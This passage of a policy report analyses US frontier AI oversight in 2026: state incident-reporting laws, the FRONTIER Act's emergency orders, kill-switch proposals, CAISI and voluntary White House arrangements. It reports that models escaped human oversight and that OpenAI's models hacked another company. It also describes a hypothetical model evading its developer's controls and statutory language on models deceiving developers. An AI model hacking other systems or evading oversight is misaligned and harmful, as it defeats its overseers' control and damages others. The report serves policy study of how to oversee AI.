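| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
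| Rulemaking power | Only to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules | Yes, including further reporting duties | No general power |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Fees on developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois is shorter than California's 15 days and can also start earlier. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the period can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company may have to report before it has finished investigating.

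### The offices in late 2026

California's system is the only one in operation. The state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Office of Emergency Services, runs an online portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risks, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* shows. The office's first yearly summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, the public has no official count of the incidents developers have reported.

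The California Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by the same date. It asked companies, academics and the public to submit their views by 1 June 2026, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

New York and Illinois are still preparing for January. Little public information is available about how many people either state has hired for the work, and none of the three laws sets a minimum staff size. New York and Illinois can recover their costs from developers, but SB 53 provides no such income, so the Office of Emergency Services has to rely on its ordinary budget or ask for more.

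### The first enforcement case

Only California could have enforced its law by late 2026, and the law's first serious test involved OpenAI. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into a hack by OpenAI's models that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

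California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It is unclear whether the suit relies on SB 53. The claim that OpenAI misled people could fall under SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk or under older consumer protection law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

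SB 53 did not cover the hack itself, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, who reported that Wiener called this a mistake. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident probably explains the gap. It includes only four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
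- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A model could therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it, if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed far below $1 billion and the model did not deceive its developer in this way. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their shorter deadlines would not apply to such a break-in. The House draft of June 2026 would have dropped the requirement of actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), but it also left out deception by a model.

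### Whether reporting is enough

Critics object that an office that only collects reports cannot stop a dangerous model. The timing of the reports supports this objection. A transparency report may appear on the day of release, a summary of internal risks may be three months old, and most incidents become reportable only after someone has died or been injured. None of the three laws would let an official who read an alarming report in time order the company to wait. The fines are also small enough for a large developer to treat as a cost of doing business.

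Supporters can reply that the offices do not work alone. The California and Illinois offices can pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, and New York's can pass them to other government bodies. The 24-hour warning goes to an authority that may have its own emergency powers. The Attorney General can also enforce a company's published framework. OpenAI's hack, for example, may not have been a reportable incident, but if the company had broken its own framework in the process, that would have been a separate violation.

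There is also a case for waiting to give a new office the power to block releases. Without experienced technical staff, the office might hold back safe models and approve dangerous ones, and its approval could give the public false confidence. A few years of reports would help a state learn which tests are useful and which companies keep their promises.

This reply is convincing for risks that build up slowly, or for a company that misrepresents its safety work, because the state has time to investigate and sue. It is much less convincing for a model that could cause a catastrophe soon after release. California legislators acknowledged part of this in SB 53's findings, where they wrote that safety would "depend in part on frontier developers taking due care."

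The hack also weakens the argument that reporting will supply the evidence for stronger laws, because official reports may leave out the near misses that lawmakers could learn the most from. New York is best placed to fix this. Its office could probably use its rulemaking power to ask for reports on near misses, but it would need a new statute to stop a model's release.

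## Proposals for a federal oversight office

No state office can order a developer to withhold a model, but members of Congress have proposed federal bodies that could. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework that would have required companies to get a licence before developing advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. An independent oversight body would have issued the licences and audited applicants. In 2024, a group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Under their bill, the office would have overseen frontier models and the advanced chips and cloud computing used to train them.

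In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a different design, a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Their bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to submit them for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have had 90 days to set up the programme, and companies that refused to take part would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) presents the programme as a way to gather evidence for later regulation. Within 360 days, the government would have had to recommend a permanent system, which could have included licensing or a new agency, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal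 AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable analysis by MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI.

### The case for federal legal powers

Companies currently decide how much the federal government learns about their models. CAISI tests models only by agreement, so a developer can decline a test or release a model despite a bad result. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations asked Senate leaders to have the government set binding safety standards and require independent audits (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to." The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

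Their letter cited that summer's incidents, in which models had escaped human oversight and broken into other systems. Some of these models were unreleased, and the signatories said companies had not been fully open about them. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would apply too late in such cases. The signatories therefore asked for tests before a company uses a model internally and before it releases the model to the public.

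The federal government is better able than a state to judge some of the worst risks. Testing whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work may require classified knowledge that state officials do not have. A federal order could also take effect across the country at once, while a state attorney general would have to persuade a court.

Competition strengthens the argument for federal oversight, because a company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that does not wait. If a federal body could hold every developer to the same standard, each would lose less business by being cautious. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, made the broader point that "no industry gets to police itself," according to her office.

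These are good reasons to give the federal government the power to inspect models and, in an emergency, stop them. But the power would be useful only if officials could recognise a dangerous model and were willing to act against a company the president favoured. That depends on who appoints the officials, how many experts they can hire and what the law lets them order.

### The June draft: a statute for CAISI

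In early June, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed proposal of 2026 for federal oversight, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Most of its titles deal with other subjects, such as jobs, cybersecurity and research, but the part on frontier models would have given CAISI a basis in statute. The Commerce Department set up the centre without a statute, so a Commerce Secretary could close it or change its mission.

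Under the draft, the Secretary would have had 60 days to establish the centre and another three months to appoint its director. The Secretary would have had to consult the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, among others, but would not have needed Senate approval for the director.

The director's duties were mostly technical:

- evaluate American and foreign AI systems;
- track how fast AI is progressing in the United States and in competing countries;
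- develop voluntary standards for protecting models against theft and tampering;
- analyse the audit reports that the draft required from developers;
- help other federal agencies run their own tests.

The draft combined this advisory body with binding duties on companies. The largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The draft's table of contents also lists whistleblower protections, but not emergency orders.

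The draft was more generous with resources, authorising special pay for experts and $100 million a year, nearly seven times CAISI's current budget. The $100 million would pay for about 400 people at the cost per person that California's Department of Justice had estimated for its own AI staff. The real number would be lower, because experienced AI researchers cost more and testing needs expensive computing. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately, because an authorisation only permits spending.

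Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But he judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced too much state law.

Obernolte also put CAISI into a separate bill, which the House Science Committee approved on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Unlike the June draft, the text published by the House Science Committee (2026) requires the director to have relevant experience. The Commerce Secretary would again appoint the director, acting through an under secretary.

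### The FRONTIER Act: an Under Secretary with rulemaking power

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the main regulatory work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and does not mention CAISI. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

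| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model at release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly compliance audit; yearly registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
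| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

The spending test would cover companies that invest heavily before they earn much. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million would be a large developer under this bill, but would not be subject to California's heavier duties, which have a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue.

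Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules governing the licensing of IVOs, and rules defining which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. The first set could make the biggest difference because it could hold every framework to a common minimum, whereas SB 53 lets each company decide what to promise. It is less clear whether that minimum could include a specific danger threshold, such as a test score above which a company must not release a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow," which suggests that the sponsors did not intend to let the Under Secretary write a full safety code.

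The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. Raising them would exempt companies whose models no longer posed a catastrophic risk as the frontier advanced. Only Congress could extend the law to the small but dangerous models that worried Newsom in 2024.

The office would learn more than its state counterparts. Developers would have to report theft of model weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt. A hack like the one by OpenAI's models would therefore be more likely to be reportable, although the bill does not define loss of control. Developers that redacted a published safety report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. After an incident, the Under Secretary could also order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment.

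The bill gives the Under Secretary much less power to act on this information. If an IVO recommended a fix, the developer would have to describe its response within 14 days, and the IVO would judge whether the response was adequate. The bill sets no express penalty for a developer that answers on time but refuses the fix, although the Under Secretary's rules might make some fixes mandatory. The Attorney General and state attorneys general who opted in could seek up to $1 million a day for breaches of the reporting duties. The only clear federal remedy for a refusal to fix a serious weakness would be an emergency order, which would require an imminent catastrophic risk.

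Advocates of stronger rules generally preferred the bill to the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI audits, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date," in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The bill cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public register of developers, as the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* noted. But it dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that employees would have no channel for reporting violations. The omission is serious because the system relies so much on what companies report about themselves.

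### An emergency order, step by step

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary, not the Under Secretary, suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Suppose the bill is law and a very large developer is using an unreleased model to write software. The developer's IVO concludes that the model can attack electricity networks without human direction and has begun to evade the company's controls. The IVO then has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who can also act without a referral.

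The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing a full finding. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger were too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and offer the company that chance promptly afterwards.

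The Secretary serves the order without notice on 5 March, and it takes effect immediately. The order might shut the model down, or only cut off its internet access until the company improves its safeguards. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. The Secretary must send a copy to four congressional committees by 8 March, but does not have to publish a provisional order.

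The company has ten days, until 15 March, to ask for an expedited hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 14 April. The Secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. However, the hearing would take place before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose, so the department would be reviewing its own order.

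The provisional order expires after 45 days, on 19 April, or seven days after the Secretary's decision, whichever comes first. The company can therefore shorten the order by requesting a hearing early. If it applied on 6 March, it would get a decision by 5 April, and the order would expire by 12 April.

To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional order is still in force. The final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and reasons behind it. The Secretary must also complete a technical assessment using the department's published methods for judging such risks, but only if the department has published any.

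A final order issued on 16 April would last 90 days, until 15 July. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. The company could ask the Secretary to lift the order at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary would have to lift it once the company had met the order's conditions or the imminent risk had passed.

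**Court review.** Until the final order, the company could sue only on constitutional grounds. After 16 April it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have ten days to set a schedule. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The judge could overturn the order if it was unlawful or "arbitrary, capricious," a standard under which judges generally defer to officials on technical questions. Either side could appeal within 30 days.

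**Penalties.** Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. A company with $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the fine could exceed its revenue for the period of the violation. The largest developers earn far more, so the criminal penalties might matter more to them. Anyone who wilfully violated an order, or directed someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison.

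This procedure protects companies fairly well against a permanent ban based on weak evidence, but it gives the Secretary a lot of discretion at the start. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of harm that may be far off. A Secretary could argue that any model able to give serious help with a biological weapon already met this definition, and no court could rule on that reading for up to 45 days.

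The deadlines could also work against the government. If the provisional order expired on 19 April before the Secretary issued a final order, the department could no longer issue one. It also could not issue a new provisional order against the same use of the model unless the facts had materially changed. A department with too few technical staff could miss the deadline and lose its power over a model that was still dangerous.

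Published weights would be harder to control. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them to evade it, but not someone who had already downloaded the model and was using it independently.

Section 8 would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Anthropic later proposed a bill that would similarly make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A single procedure gives companies certainty and makes it harder for a president to improvise a ban under an older law, but no other department can step in if the Commerce Secretary will not act.

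### A regulator created in one line

The FRONTIER Act creates the position of Under Secretary in one sentence of its definitions, which says that the Commerce Secretary shall appoint the official. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that this person would be one of the world's most important AI regulators. All the other under secretaries of Commerce need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. The post suggested that the difference was accidental. The June draft gave most of the Under Secretary's responsibilities to CAISI's director, whom the Secretary would also have appointed, and the sponsors seem to have changed the title without changing the method of appointment.

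The bill authorises no funding for the office and gives it no special hiring powers. Large developers would pay fees, but these would cover only the cost of registering them, not the cost of writing rules, licensing IVOs, reading incident reports or preparing the evidence for an emergency order.

A weak office would affect some parts of the law much more than others. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors a year after enactment, even if the Under Secretary had issued no rules, but the duty to hire an IVO would start only a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one. If the office lacked staff, or its head disliked the policy, the bill's most demanding oversight might never begin. Federal rulemaking often takes more than a year, so completing three sets of rules in 180 days would be difficult even for an established agency.

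In the bill's defence, the Commerce Secretary could assign CAISI's staff to the Under Secretary, and Congress could provide money in a later spending bill. The sponsors may also have left CAISI out because Obernolte's separate bill already covered it. But the criticism is about more than drafting, because the House could pass one bill without the other, and a regulator that borrows its experts can lose them when the department's priorities change.

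Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would create an Office of AI Security under a head confirmed by the Senate. It would also add corrective orders, which would let the government require a developer to fix a problem.

Establishing an Office of AI Security in law, with a Senate-confirmed head, answers the complaint about how the July bill created the post. Senators could question the nominee about technical experience and ties to AI companies. Confirmation can take months, however, so the office might have to start work under an acting head. Without money for experts, it would also be little stronger than the July version. Whether it would have enough resources depends on what the full text provides for funding and hiring.

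Corrective orders may be the more important change. Under the July bill, officials who learned that a developer was poorly protecting its model weights from theft might have had to wait until the risk was imminent to act. A corrective order would let them require better security earlier, while the company kept operating. Officials would also have less reason to stretch the meaning of "imminent" to cover ordinary failures.

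### Other ways to stop a model

On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, another House group announced the AI Kill Switch Act. The act followed the hack by OpenAI's models and would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said it was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm." Companies would have to be able to switch their models off, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

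The kill switch requirement addresses the risk that a company cannot obey an emergency order quickly because its model is running in many data centres and nobody has planned how to stop it. SB 1047 had a similar requirement.

The two House bills would also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, another law can authorise such a restriction only if it expressly refers to section 8. If Congress passed both bills without adding that reference, it would be unclear whether Homeland Security could act on an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would have to choose between giving one department clear responsibility and giving two departments the power to act, so that either could do so if the other failed to.

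On 19 November, Jacobs published an outline of the SAFE AI Act with Reps. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Its main requirements resemble those of the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The sponsors promised both emergency authority and due process, but when they announced the outline they did not say which official would issue an emergency order. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text from experts and the relevant committees.

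The Senate draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Klobuchar worked on in September would go further by letting the government block the release of an unsafe model. It would also put a duty of care on developers, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Courts usually apply such a duty after somebody has been hurt, when they decide whether the company should have done more. The power to block a release would let officials act before then.

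SB 1047 left developers to judge whether a release was too risky, but the Senate draft would give that decision to the government. This power is broader than an emergency order if officials can use it without showing that a catastrophe is imminent. It is narrower than the 2025 Energy Department programme, which would have required testing of every covered model before release.

A law that only blocked releases would leave an important gap, because a company can use a model internally for months before selling access to it. Several of the incidents that prompted these bills involved models in testing. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would cover the period before release, since it applies to development and internal use.

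Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a more modest bill in July. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) aims to improve how the government tracks AI incidents and risks, and provides for an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. Better tracking would help officials decide when to use an emergency power, but it would not be a substitute for that power.

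### How the designs compare

The three versions of the Obernolte and Trahan proposal differ most in the regulator's standing and resources.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Office of AI Security |
| Who chooses its head | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Senate must confirm the head |
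| Money | $100 million a year authorised | Fees for registration only | Full text to follow |
| Staff | Special pay for experts | No special provision | Full text to follow |
| Main power over a model | Voluntary standards | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | Adds corrective orders |

The June draft would have produced the most capable testers but given them little authority. The July bill included strong powers but no dedicated money to support them. An oversight office should have both the powers and the testers, because a Secretary who has to justify an emergency order within 45 days needs people who can test the model in that time.

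Neither version would have been independent of the president. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, who would have chosen CAISI's director or the Under Secretary. A president could therefore protect a favoured company by telling the Secretary not to act, or pressure a critic's company by asking for an order against it. The courts could correct an unjustified final order but could not easily force a reluctant Secretary to issue an order. Senate confirmation would make it harder to appoint an unqualified loyalist, but would not by itself stop a president from dismissing the head of the office.

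The 2023 framework dealt with this problem more directly by calling for an independent licensing body. Congress has traditionally given such bodies several members with fixed terms, as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A commission might decide too slowly in an emergency, so there is a case for letting a single official issue the first order. The FRONTIER Act could still reduce the risk of political misuse by moving the hearing to an independent judge and requiring a technical assessment before every final order. At present it requires an assessment only if the Secretary has published methods, so the Secretary can avoid this check by publishing none.

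## The case against a new regulator, and the voluntary arrangements in its place

President Trump and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, think the United States can manage frontier AI without a new agency. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether AI needed guardrails, he spoke of "a belief that there should be tremendous self-regulation" and said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Kratsios favours regulating AI sector by sector, MeriTalk reported. The administration has relied mostly on voluntary tests and pledges, though in June 2026 it used export law to force one company to withdraw two models.

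### The arguments against a new agency

One reason to wait is that lawmakers do not yet know which risks will matter most, and rules are hard to change once companies and officials have organised their work around them. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, and later events support it. The Biden administration chose the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, and legislators were still copying it in 2026. California's 2025 list of critical safety incidents did not cover the model hacks that became known a year later, and by then New York and Illinois had adopted the same list.

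But those were failures of statutes, and an agency that can write rules is one way to correct them. New York's office, for example, could probably close the gap in the list. Voluntary schemes can also focus on the wrong danger. The tests in Trump's June 2026 order measure only how well a model can attack computers, so they would not identify a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking.

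Other critics worry about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. A handful of companies have a lot at stake in every rule on frontier models, and few other people follow the details. The companies also employ most of the experts an agency would want to hire, and can offer its officials jobs later. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS. A sceptic could see that as a request for protection from competition, since an established company can afford a licence more easily than a newcomer.

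In September 2026, two free-market groups, the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, joined 26 other organisations in a letter to Trump, published by ARI (2026), that criticised the administration's voluntary scheme for keeping its terms confidential. The signatories warned that sharing the terms only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. A regulator usually has to publish its proposed rules, take comments and defend the result in court, while officials can negotiate a voluntary scheme in private. The risk of capture is therefore a poor reason to prefer private agreements, though it does justify open procedures and strict conflict-of-interest rules.

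Licensing could also shut out small developers. If an application cost $5 million to prepare, that would be 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but 10 percent for one that takes in $50 million. A three-month wait for approval would hurt a startup living on its investors' money more than a company with other products to sell. This is a strong argument against the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, but a much weaker one against the FRONTIER Act, which requires no licence and exempts smaller firms from its heavier duties.

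Kratsios's sector-by-sector approach assumes that existing agencies and courts can already address most harms. A medical regulator is better placed than a general AI office to judge a program that reads X-rays, and a bank supervisor knows more about lending. Where no regulator is responsible, injured people can sue, and the risk of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful even about harms that no official has foreseen. California did not need a new agency to sue OpenAI in November 2026.

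Existing laws and sector regulators work well for ordinary harms but badly for catastrophic risks. Courts usually act after the damage is done, and no company could fully compensate the victims of a biological attack. Federal computer fraud law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, so it is hard to apply when a model breaks in against its developer's wishes. A general-purpose model still in development belongs to no single sector, so a sector regulator may have no reason to examine it until a hospital or bank starts using it.

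### CAISI

CAISI does much of the technical work that a federal AI regulator would need, but lacks a regulator's powers. At Biden's direction, the Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

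The centre's name has since changed again. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," and the centre now calls itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, on its website. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The bills in Congress in summer 2026 used the earlier name, CAISI.

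NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for hidden weaknesses and helps to protect American technology from foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. That last task could make the centre reluctant to publish a harsh finding about an American company, because a foreign regulator might use the finding.

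By mid-2026 five developers, not including Meta, had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model, wait for the results or fix problems the testers find.

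Officials and legislators agree that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) needs more money. Trahan's office put its budget at $15 million a year, while Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* gives $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years. At the cost per person that California's Department of Justice estimated for its own AI staff, $15 million would pay for about 60 people and no computing. Obernolte thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Kratsios told him at a hearing in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop (2026) reported. People can therefore oppose a new regulator and still support government testing.

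In April 2026 the Commerce Department abruptly changed its choice of director for the centre. It had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but dropped him while he was still joining and appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department said only that it wanted to go in a different direction. Mitchell noted that Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. No statute constrained the department, so it could make the change without anyone else's approval.

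CAISI's freedom to publish was in doubt by June. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in the centre as concern about national security grew. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote a letter responding to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked the White House to let it publish where possible, because outside researchers and businesses used the results. CAISI has since posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so any ban was not total, although the administration can more easily publish findings about a Chinese company than about an American one.

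### The June 2026 order on AI security

The order grew out of White House concern about Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws without human help. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying an order under which such models would be released "after they've been proven safe."

According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump rejected a draft order hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Trump feared that the order could make the United States lose ground to China, according to an Associated Press report cited in THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to some models before their public release. The version he signed on 2 June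 cut this to 30 days, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes how the order is meant to work. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer may ask whether its unfinished model will qualify and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners." The developer and the government choose those partners together. The early access is meant to let organisations such as power companies strengthen their defences before the model becomes widely available.

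The order therefore selects models by what they can do, not by how much computation went into them. This partly meets Newsom's objection to SB 1047, since a small model that was very good at hacking would qualify. The disadvantage is that developers cannot run the classified test themselves. A developer can count operations before training begins, but under the order it may not know whether its model will qualify until it asks. Ropes & Gray add that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, and that early access could give the chosen partners a commercial advantage.

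Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. Ropes & Gray nevertheless expect that taking part could become the normal standard of care, which would put informal pressure on companies that stay out. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to share information about software flaws and fix them, and directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

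Other agencies therefore took the lead on the most sensitive tests, although NIST helped design them. The NSA knows more about attacking computers than a small standards body can, and attackers might learn from a public test for dangerous hacking skills. But Congress and the public cannot tell whether a secret test is too easy, and by 9 September the administration had still not published the framework's terms.

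### The export-control directive

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his Commerce Department issued Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

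Public reports traced Lutnick's letter to another American company, which had warned senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The letter cited the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. It called the directive a misunderstanding and argued that other public models could produce similar results, according to *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*.

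On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. The same day, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The developer could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert.

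The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that foreign military intelligence might use. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying that regulation to every foreigner. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, was not an export. A pending bill would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members of Congress think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority.

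Section 3(c) of the June order did not prevent any of this, because it limits only what that section authorises. It does not stop officials from using older laws to require a licence. A developer could cooperate fully with the voluntary framework and still face a compulsory order under rules written for other technologies.

The episode also shows that export law fits the danger poorly, because it controls access by foreigners, while an American criminal could use the same hacking tool. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept the models available to Americans and still complied with the letter of the law. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could cover every user, and the company would have a right to a hearing.

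### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

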